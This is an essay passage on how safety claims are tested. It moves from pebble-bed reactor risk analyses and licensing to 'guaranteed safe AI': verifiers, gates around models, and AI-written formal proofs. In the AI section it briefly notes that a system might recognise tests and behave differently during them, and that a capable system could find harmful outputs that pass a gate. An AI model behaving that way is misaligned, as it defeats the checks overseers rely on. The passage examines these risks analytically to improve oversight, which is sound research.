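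The Th-100 was to have two automatic systems. The Control and Limitation System would run the reactor and shut it down if important measurements left their safe range. If that system failed, the Reactor Protection System would take over. Each critical measurement would have three sensors, and the systems would act when two of them showed a problem, with a disconnected sensor counted as showing a problem.

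Visagie tried this logic on three scenarios. In one, operators trying to raise the plant's output also raise the power of a reactor that has a neutron alarm. When a second neutron sensor passes its limit, all the rods drop. In another, a humidity sensor reads high, and a maintenance crew disconnects the wrong sensor to recalibrate it. The system now counts two bad readings, isolates the steam generator and inserts the control rods. In the last, a turbine trips in hot weather, which hardly involves human error.

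The automatic systems respond well each time, but designers had foreseen these mistakes and sensors could detect them. The AVR's staff did something different in 1978, when they left the moisture sensors connected but changed their range. A similar change at a Th-100 could disable both automatic systems, because both use the same sensors.

Visagie estimated the risk with *fault trees*. An analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it, adding the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone and multiplying those of failures that must occur together. The yearly probabilities were 0.0018 for a group of rods failing to go in, 0.0062 for a controller failure and 0.0068 for a sensor failure. Visagie used a probability of 0.1 for a human error.

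The Control and Limitation System fails if either of two groups of rods sticks or its controller breaks, which comes to about 0.0098 a year. The Reactor Protection System has two controllers, and both have to break, so its total is only about 0.0038. Visagie multiplied these by 0.000004, the yearly probability that a pressure vessel fails catastrophically:

0.0098 × 0.0038 × 0.000004 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

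That is one large release in almost seven billion years. But the human error figure appears in only one place, where it multiplies the already small chance that two sensors fail together. Even if the operators made that error every time, the result would rise by only about 1%, because Visagie's calculation includes almost no way for operators to do harm.

The formula also does not represent how a hot pebble bed core stops its own chain reaction or loses heat through the vessel wall. Visagie pessimistically assumed that a dangerous condition already existed and that there was no containment building. The result therefore depends on two control systems and a steel vessel, all of which people have to design, install and test.

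The formula also contains a mistake. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two systems is correct only if they fail independently, but they use the same rods and sensors. If the rods stick, both systems fail. Visagie states the rule for this situation, X·X = X, which means that a failure appearing twice should count only once. Let R be the probability that rods stick, and a and b the probabilities of the other failures in each system. Then:

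(R + a)(R + b) becomes R + ab

R is 0.0036, so the probability that both systems fail is also about 0.0036, rather than 0.000037. Treating the shared sensors the same way gives a probability of a large release of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year. That is almost 100 times Visagie's result and slightly above the target of 1 × 10⁻⁸ that Visagie set for the design.

The corrected risk is still tiny, and it would be lower if the calculation included the core's ability to shut itself down. But the calculation also leaves out releases in which gas escapes through a broken pipe or an open relief valve while the vessel stays intact, which makes the result too low. Visagie also ignored how often people test the equipment. A controller that fails silently stays out of action until somebody checks it, on average for half the interval between tests. At Visagie's failure rate of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a controller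 would be out of action about 0.03% of the time with monthly tests, 0.3% with yearly tests and 1.6% if nobody tested it for five years. Visagie's figure of 0.62% matches a test every two years, which is cautious for a well-run plant but too low for a neglected one. Kletz wrote that many industrial accidents had happened because staff neglected protective equipment or tested it less often than its designers had assumed.

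Another of Visagie's results supports Kletz's order of remedies. After a leak in the steam generator, a single valve has to open to let the helium flow to a separate cooler. Visagie estimated an 11% yearly probability that the control system would fail to reach the required state, and attributed about 80% of that to the valve. Adding a second valve alongside it would lower the probability to 3.2%. A core that could lose its heat without any such valve would lower it to 2.4%, and Visagie preferred this option.

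The dissertation was meant to support an application to American regulators for fewer operators. Passive cooling reduces the number of people who have to act quickly in an accident. But the American crews who ended all 37 incidents safely were often dealing with errors left by designers and maintenance staff, and a plant with fewer operators has fewer people to notice such errors.

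## How reviewers test a claim that an accident is impossible

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, began a review of the PBMR after Exelon, then a partner in the project, asked it in December 2000 to consider how it might license the reactor in the United States. According to the NRC's *Preapplication Review*, a timeline of the process, Exelon announced in April 2002 that it was leaving the project, and the NRC closed the review that September. By then the NRC's staff had assessed Exelon's plan for getting a licence, but not the reactor's design.

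### Exelon's licensing plan

Exelon proposed to sort possible accidents by how often analysts expected them to happen, and to set radiation limits for each group:

| Group | Expected frequency at one plant | Exelon's description |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated events | More than once in 40 years | Likely during the plant's life |
| Design basis events | Once in 40 to once in 10,000 years | Likely somewhere among several hundred plants |
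| Emergency planning events | Once in 10,000 to once in 2 million years | Unlikely even among several hundred plants |

The figure of 2 million years comes from accident statistics. An American's chance of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000 a year, and the NRC's goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to that risk. The limit is therefore 5 in 10 million a year, or once in 2 million years. Exelon reasoned that any accident rarer than this would meet the goal however severe it was, though it still planned to check rarer accidents for a sudden jump in severity.

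In its licensing plan, Exelon expected every accident in the rarest group to expose people outside the plant to some radiation. A small dose isn't necessarily harmful, and licensing a reactor on this basis is normal. But Exelon treated harm as improbable, while the PBMR company said in its publicity that a meltdown was "impossible".

In October 2001, William Travers of the NRC staff wrote in *Licensing Approach for Exelon's Pebble Bed Modular Reactor*, a draft for the agency's commissioners, that the process did not appear to present "any unsurmountable obstacles" to a later finding that the public would be adequately protected. In March 2002, the staff wrote to Exelon that the plan was "a reasonable process" if Exelon carried it out adequately. But the plan depended on a probabilistic risk assessment, a systematic list of possible accidents with their probabilities and consequences. Exelon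 had not supplied one, so the staff could not check which group an accident belonged in.

The staff also expected the assessment to have "relatively large uncertainties", because engineers had little experience of how often a PBMR's parts would fail or how its fuel would perform. Travers listed four problems that were left unresolved in a review of an earlier American gas-cooled design and might also apply to the PBMR: the fuel, the leak-tightness of the containment, the computer programs that predict how radioactive material moves, and the system that cools the cavity around the vessel.

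The staff suggested that Exelon add some fixed limits that did not depend on probabilities. Their examples were the highest pebble temperature, disturbed arrangements of the pebbles and helium bypassing the fuel. Specialists have since proposed the last two as reasons for the AVR's unexpectedly hot fuel. Exelon agreed in principle but had not proposed any figures by the following March.

The containment remained unsettled too. A diagram in Exelon's plan, borrowed from the earlier American design, implied that a plant could meet its limits even if the building did not hold in radioactivity. The staff thought this contradicted *defence in depth*, the principle that safety should never depend on a single layer of protection, and expected to put the question to the commissioners. *Exelon preapplication update* (Cubbage, 2002), an internal NRC email, reported that Exelon's paper on containment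 would be delayed until the end of the year because the South Africans were reassessing that part of the plant.

### "Practically eliminated"

The IAEA uses the term *practically eliminated* for accidents that a designer must rule out, and it rejects the phrase "catastrophe free". Its current guidance, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), applies mainly to water-cooled reactors, though most of its reasoning would suit a pebble bed.

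The term covers only accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity, or release it too early for the authorities to protect people, and that no reasonable measure could make less severe. The designer has to list these accidents for every way of operating the plant and every place that holds fuel. For each one, the IAEA accepts either of two arguments:

- **The accident is physically impossible.** The designer must show that the laws of nature prevent it, given the reactor's inherent characteristics. The argument cannot rely on operators or on active equipment such as pumps. The IAEA prefers this argument but expects it to work only in "very specific cases".
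- **The accident is extremely unlikely, with a high level of confidence.** The designer must show that the plant has enough protective measures, that they are robust, and that they do not all depend on the same thing. Computer models need validation, and the analysis has to take account of gaps in knowledge. Meeting a numerical probability target is not enough.

In some heavy-water reactors, one dangerous form of meltdown, in which molten fuel sprays out under high pressure, is physically impossible. The fuel sits in many separate pressure tubes, which fail when they get very hot, so the pressure escapes before much of the core can melt. Other forms of meltdown are still possible.

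The designer must show that a burst reactor vessel is "extremely unlikely", because no safety system could cope with one. This means choosing suitable steel, keeping defects to a minimum, showing that the vessel tolerates those that remain, and knowing how they grow. Inspections must continue for as long as the plant runs. Visagie's calculation for the Th-100 used a single number for the same accident.

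By these standards, a burst steam generator was physically impossible in the original PBMR, which had no steam generator. Air could get into the core if pipes broke, so the company would have had to show that this was extremely unlikely. Overheating after a loss of helium is harder to classify. The core needed no active equipment to cool itself, but the claim that the fuel would stay below its temperature limit depended on the temperature calculation being right. The IAEA wants margins large enough to cover the uncertainties and to avoid "cliff edge" effects, in which a small change makes the outcome much worse. The PBMR's smaller calculated margin, 33 degrees, was less than the difference between the results of its designers' two programs.

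The IAEA also accounts for latent errors. If an earlier mistake could stop a protective system from working, plant staff have to test and inspect that system regularly. Practical elimination does not remove the need for emergency planning, most of which the PBMR company had called obsolete.

### Plants that need no human action

The NRC now has a test for plants said to need no action from their operators. The test is in Part 53, a set of licensing rules that the commissioners approved in March 2026 after nearly six years of work, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that developers can still use the older rules, and that Part 53 is easier to adapt to reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

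Part 53 calls such a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" and gives it a separate set of staffing rules. The conditions appear in the government's online code, under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. When it licenses the plant, the NRC has to find that:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on people to bring an accident under control.
2. A risk assessment shows that this holds for the events analysed.
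3. An analysis of the plant's functions shows that none of those required for safety relies on human action.
4. The plant responds to accidents using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, whether people do the wrong thing or fail to act. Equipment failures must not credibly require anyone to take over by hand.
5. Adequate defence in depth does not depend on any important human action.

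The fourth condition comes closest to the claim that "no human error or equipment failure" can cause harm, but it is much narrower because it covers only credible errors in the accidents that analysts have studied. Someone has to decide which errors are credible, and experience helps. A designer can meet the condition with inherent characteristics or with engineered protection against mistakes. The AVR's moisture protection would have failed the condition because the staff repeatedly disabled that protection in 1978. The Th-100's automatic systems might also fail it because they share sensors.

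The five conditions don't cover whether the designers calculated the temperatures correctly or whether the factory made good fuel. The NRC has to examine both separately. A plant that meets all five conditions still needs operators. *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a neighbouring section of the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires them to be qualified, among other things, to keep the plant within the technical limits of its licence.

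### When the safety argument is wrong

Reviewers who apply these tests still have to decide how far to trust the designer's argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that matters has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

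The vertical bar means "if the argument is". Suppose a report puts the chance of a serious release at 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 10⁻³ a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but they give:

(10⁻⁷ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁵

The result is one in 100,000, a hundred times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the designers replaced "one in ten million" with "impossible", the first term would fall to zero, but the total would drop by only 1%. The stronger wording barely changes the total unless the argument behind it is also more reliable.

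A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Long arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One analysis behind the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took around 30 steps to show that the machine would not create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk the analysis calculated, below 2 in a billion a year.

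The collider's safety argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, when people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at under 10⁻¹² a year. So a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. P(harm | flawed) may therefore be small, but it is also the hardest of the numbers to estimate.

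Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in the theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Similarly, nobody disputed the theory of heat flow behind the AVR's temperature predictions, but the model left out bypass flow. The AVR's staff also made a calculation mistake in 1976, when they used a wrong formula for the gas temperature.

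When a risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. With a moderate risk, a mistake could just as easily make the estimate too high as too low. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of an even smaller probability that another collider would create a disastrous black hole.

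Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can be certain that it is safe. No plausible mechanism connects a pencil with a catastrophe, they say, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. But a nuclear reactor contains an obvious hazard. They also accept that no argument can remove all doubt, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider with three arguments. They said that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which did not would keep their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars.

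A containment building can protect against errors in a reactor's safety case, much as a second argument can protect against errors in the case that a collider is safe. If the building would hold in nine out of ten of the releases that the designers had wrongly ruled out, the total risk in the example would fall from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁶. Reducing the 10⁻⁷ figure could not achieve that. This strongly supports the NRC staff's decision to emphasise protections that do not depend on a risk calculation. However, the containment has to be independent of the flaw, because a building that relies on the same wrong estimate of gas pressure or air supply may also fail.

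### What a clean record proves

A reviewer can also ask how long similar reactors have run without an accident. If the probability of an accident is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore:

p ≤ 3/n

For the AVR's 21 years, this gives an upper limit of 0.14 accidents a year, or one every seven years. The AVR was almost certainly safer than that, but its accident record alone cannot show it. Reviewers would need 30,000 years of operation without an accident to support a figure of one in 10,000 a year, and 6 million years to support Exelon's figure of one in 2 million. A hundred identical reactors would take 300 years to build up the first record and 60,000 to build up the second.

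A clean record is also weak evidence that the safety argument is sound. In the earlier example, a reactor with a flawed argument has a one in a thousand chance of an accident each year, so it has a 98% chance of running for 21 years without one. A reviewer who initially put the chance of a flaw at 1% should lower that estimate only to 0.98% after those 21 years.

Reviewers learn much more by testing a prediction that can fail without an accident. The melted wires at the AVR showed that the fuel was hotter than anyone had calculated, although nothing had gone visibly wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check. If a risk model also predicts smaller and more common accidents, reviewers can compare those predictions with what happens.

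### "Possibly perfect" systems

Engineers who assess safety software can use a claim of perfection without accepting it as certain. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought so much code could plausibly be free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once per thousand times it was needed. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults.

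It would be wrong to multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, as Visagie did for the Th-100. Experiments have shown that even separately written programs tend to fail in the same difficult situations. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the probability that the main system fails when needed, pA, by the probability that the backup is imperfect, pB:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

This works because a perfect backup never fails, so both systems can fail only if the backup is imperfect. At worst, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. If pA is one in a thousand and reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the risk is at most one in 100,000 each time the plant needs protection. "Perfect" means that the system will never have a critical design failure, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby thought regulators might accept high confidence in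 such a claim, given enough evidence, "but not accept certainty".

The same reasoning suggests a better case for the PBMR than the one its promoters made. Passive cooling was simple enough to be possibly perfect, and the plant also had powered systems for removing heat. If the passive cooling had turned out to be imperfect, those systems would have protected the public as well as the owner's investment. The benefit disappears in any accident that disables the powered systems. If a broken pipe did that, pA would be 1, and the risk would depend entirely on whether the passive cooling worked.

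Reviewers also have to estimate pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. For example, someone who has misunderstood the plant could be too confident about both. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, reviewers can reach a cautious figure from three estimates. Littlewood and Povyakalo developed this cautious approach further in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, but the problem of connected beliefs remains central to this work.

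### Can anyone prove that a reactor is this reliable?

John Downer of the University of Bristol doubts that calculations can ever establish the reliability that reactors need. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that engineering tests and models have inherent limits, so even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors. One of his examples is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, whose fuselage failed in 1988. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses it to challenge the idea that every failure results from an error that somebody could have foreseen. If he is right, more careful checking can lower the chance of a flaw but never remove it.

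Airliners seem to contradict this view, because regulators use reliability calculations to help approve them and they are extremely safe. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer replies that the calculations cannot work in principle, but work in practice for reasons specific to aviation. The success of aviation therefore does not show that the same calculations work for reactors. One obvious difference is that airliners of a single type can fly for millions of hours, and engineers learn from what breaks. There are far fewer reactors of any one design, and no PBMR has ever been built.

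A defender of passive safety could answer that conduction through graphite is much simpler than an airliner, and that simple systems have fewer places where an error could go unnoticed. Littlewood and Rushby rely on the same idea when they treat a simple backup as possibly perfect. The argument is good for the basic physics but weaker for a heap of moving pebbles, which also looked simple until melt wires in the AVR showed that its core was hotter than calculated.

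Better tests would also help. The IAEA's *Proposal for a Technology-Neutral Safety Approach for New Reactor Designs* (2007) recommends test facilities, and possibly pilot plants, until engineers understand a new type of reactor as well as they understand existing ones. A pilot plant could have shown whether the PBMR's temperature predictions were right, but no pilot plant runs long enough to show that a serious accident would happen less than once in 2 million years.

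Downer's argument implies that nobody can prove the risk is as low as calculated, but the risk may still be that low. Regulators can reasonably license a reactor without such proof if several independent protections would all have to fail before anyone was harmed. The argument is much more damaging to a design whose makers use the calculated risk as their reason for leaving out some of those protections.

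## What "safe by construction" means for a learned AI system

Eskom wanted a reactor in which physics ruled out a catastrophe, so that safety didn't depend on operators or rest on a clean record. Some AI researchers want something similar for *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on its examples. Engineers can read every weight and still not know how the system will respond to an unfamiliar input.

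Tests alone leave a lot of doubt about whether a system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. A million miles is weak support for that conclusion, because 95% confidence would take three million such miles, by the same arithmetic as for the reactors' clean records. The conclusion also stops holding if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

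### Who wants to build such systems

The idea comes from software engineering, where a program is *correct by construction* if a computer derives it from a formal statement of what it must do. The program satisfies that statement from the outset, so nobody has to test it for mistakes. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending this approach to advanced AI. *Provably safe systems* called this the only path to advanced AI that people can control. A year later both joined Dalrymple, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and 13 others in grouping several such proposals under the name *guaranteed safe AI*.

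Two organisations took up versions of the idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's decisions against a mathematical model of their effects. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Its planned "Scientist AI" would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, and could estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm.

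These are research aims, not claims about products on sale. Dalrymple and colleagues call their work a position paper and say that every main part of the plan is difficult. That is a better start than the PBMR company's claim that a test at another reactor had "proved" a meltdown impossible in its own type. The finished guarantees that companies announced in 2026 cover ordinary software, not the AI systems that helped write the proofs.

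### A specification, a world model and a verifier

The kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues propose has three parts. The *specification* is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces evidence that outsiders can inspect.

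One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification would limit the risk that a sequence could help someone produce a pathogen or a poison. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI system itself would verify that each sequence's risk stays below the limit, and the laboratory would make only the sequences that pass.

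The guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Automated attempts to trick the system rank at 4 or 5. Strong guarantees start at 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has left unchecked.

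Everything still depends on the world model. Suppose that it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and that somebody has proved a plan safe for n steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability that the plan is safe in reality:

P(safe) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, that is at least 99.9% for a plan of 1,000 steps, about 90% for 100,000 steps and only 37% for a million, even if the proof is flawless. Ord and colleagues made the same point about safety reports, and it favours short tasks. The paper suggests letting a system run for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

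Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to base world models on the laws of physics and build them up from simple components whose behaviour engineers can prove. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this as a very ambitious option but add that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. The PBMR's designers had a small version of this problem, because they could not use the equation for heat flow to work out how well old graphite conducts heat.

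People are even harder to model. The paper proposes listing everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case on the list. This comes close to what the IAEA means by "foolproof", and the list makes clear which human errors the guarantee covers. A short list leaves out some errors, but a list of everything people could do may make the proof impossible.

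A proof can concern the trained network, a gate around it, or ordinary software that an AI system has written or examined. The differences matter because a sound guarantee about one of these may have no bearing on the others:

| Object of the proof | Example of a guarantee | Something it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | No small change to this photograph changes the label | Whether the label is right |
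| Gate around the network | No DNA sequence on a forbidden list reaches the machine | Dangerous sequences missing from the list |
| Ordinary software | The program does not crash on any input under 64 MB | How the AI system that wrote the proof behaves elsewhere |

### A guarantee about a network

Consider a network that recognises road signs. It gives every possible sign a score and chooses the highest. For one photograph, "stop" scores 2 points more than the runner-up. Suppose mathematicians have also shown that the gap between "stop" and any rival changes by at most 8 points for each unit of change in the photograph. If d is the size of a change, then:

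new gap ≥ 2 − 8d

The gap stays above zero as long as d is less than 2/8, or 0.25, so no change smaller than that can flip the answer. This guarantee covers more altered photographs than anyone could test, including those an attacker would look for.

The figure of 8 comes from the network's structure. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can magnify a difference by a limited amount. If each of three layers can at most double a difference, the network can multiply it by at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The method works less well for deep networks. With 50 layers that each magnify a difference by at most 1.5, the limit is about 640 million, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to three billionths. The network might be perfectly stable in practice, because the worst cases in all 50 layers rarely coincide, but researchers could not prove that with this method. They can calculate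 tighter limits, or train a network to magnify less, though this often makes it less accurate.

The meaning of 0.25 depends on how one measures a change. A common method gives each pixel a brightness from 0 to 1, squares the change in every pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.0025 each gives 0.25, a difference nobody would notice. A small sticker that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each gives 5, 20 times the limit, although any driver would still recognise the sign.

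The guarantee also doesn't establish that "stop" was the right answer. If the network has misread a speed limit sign as a stop sign, the proof shows only that it will misread slightly altered copies the same way. Each photograph needs its own calculation, and for one with a gap of 0.1, the guaranteed distance is only 0.0125. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the car brakes in time.

In the IAEA's terms, the calculation eliminates a specified hazard, which is a real achievement. But the hazard is narrow, and it is hard to specify one for a chatbot that would be as useful to eliminate, because nobody has a measure of distance that reliably captures differences in meaning. Adding "not" to a question barely changes the text but should change the answer, while rewording the whole question should leave the answer the same.

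In a 2023 paper about learned components in safety-critical systems, Saddek Bensalem and colleagues argued that existing methods could not achieve provable guarantees for such systems, and that researchers should aim for provable *statistical* guarantees instead. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can accept much of this, since their own definition includes limits on probability. But they have good reason to want more than statistics from tests, because such statistics assume that the inputs in use will resemble the inputs in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this assumption fails badly if a system can recognise tests and behaves differently during them.

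### A gate around the model

It is often easier to check an output than to understand the system that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than a program that plays it well. A short piece of code can reject every illegal move by a chess program, however incomprehensible the program is, without any proof about how it chooses its moves.

A gate works on the same principle. The learned system proposes an action, which is carried out only if a separate checker approves it. The checker can be small and can stay the same when the developer retrains the model, whereas a proof about the network's weights no longer applies once the weights change.

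It is hard to specify what the gate should reject. "Never give harmful advice" is a reasonable instruction to a person, but a formal version would need a detailed model of the reader and of what happens after the reader acts. Engineers could use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden subjects, but a capable system searching for outputs that pass the gate may find harmful ones that the substitute doesn't catch. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also consider requiring the system never to give advice it "believes" is harmful, but engineers would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

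Engineers can make the specification strict enough that everything it permits is safe, though it also blocks many harmless outputs. This is a sound approach when a refusal does little harm, as with a DNA order that a human can review later. It is harder to apply in a moving car, where doing nothing is itself dangerous. The paper therefore calls for a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the car to a safe state, and for monitors that detect when the real surroundings no longer match the world model. Kletz ranked engineered equipment of this kind below removing the hazard.

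A gate can also be a learned system, like LawZero's, which would estimate the risk of an action. Such a gate may be very useful, particularly if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. However, it also requires evidence about its own errors, because the problem of guaranteeing a network's behavior now applies to the gate.

### Software that AI writes and proves

Until recently, the obvious objection to this approach was the labor it required. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which specialists proved correct. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few companies would do that much work to prove anything about ordinary software, let alone about AI systems.

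Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) largely removes that objection for one class of software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned each test into a formal statement that the program never crashes on *any* input, and Claude wrote the proof.

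EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and all inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of random testing could have covered them all. The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, which is very large even compared with seL4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because proving that software does not crash is much weaker than proving that it does what its designers specified. But Claude proved some stronger properties too, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression tool, follows its published standard. Claude also found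 and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier fuzz tests had missed.

Others obtained similar results within weeks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports an end-to-end proof for a program compiled for x86, the kind of processor in most PCs, whereas Anthropic's proofs were for RISC-V, a simpler and less common design. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messages, not Signal's whole software library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

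Claude and DeepMind's agents are learned systems that nobody has proved reliable, but their results are trustworthy because a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models. If the model generates nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a gate in the full sense because it is small, it applies an exact standard, and a rejected proof does no harm.

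These proofs therefore support the idea of guaranteed safe AI. They show that an untrusted model can do trustworthy work behind a good gate, and they make it much easier to build gates and other protective software. They are not evidence that Claude is safe in other uses, because an AI system that writes a perfect proof about a compression library could still give somebody dangerous medical advice.

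Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. A customer could then detect if somebody had substituted a cheaper model or tampered with the text. This would help to enforce a guarantee, since a certificate for one model doesn't cover another that a company secretly runs in its place. But the method works equally well for safe and harmful responses, though its proofs are easy to misread as evidence of safety.

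### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the right property was proved. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the new methods but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the property. A failed test shows one bug that anyone can inspect, while a proof is a claim about all cases, so one mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker may undermine the whole result. He notes that even seL4 and other famous verified programs have had bugs.

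Anthropic and Zellic proved properties of compiled programs, so people don't have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. If the compiler introduces a mistake, the proof will fail. People still have to trust that the proof's models of the processor and of Linux are right. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's proofs don't cover problems caused by programs doing several things at once, code loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware.

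A side project by Anthropic shows that a proof can cover something slightly different from what people care about. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that behaved differently turned out to be known edge cases. This was a good outcome, but the team needed the test to measure how closely the formal description matched the real language.

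Specifications are wrong more often than one might expect. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 exercises in writing programs and proving them correct. The reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of them. If that happens with self-contained exercises, a formal definition of "harm to a human being" will need much more checking. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells help with that work, but the audit suggests that they are right.

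Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model and measurements that connect those symbols to the world. Dickson argued that the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, involve too much biology to model in the necessary detail. He did not expect AI progress to remove these limits soon. He also argued that a guarantee can't just be shipped with a physical device, because someone has to inspect the device to know that it still matches the description.

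The new proofs weaken the part of this case that concerns labour, because AI now quickly writes proofs that used to take experts a long time. They don't affect the argument about biology, because human bodies have no equivalent to the exact definition of every machine instruction that comes with software libraries.

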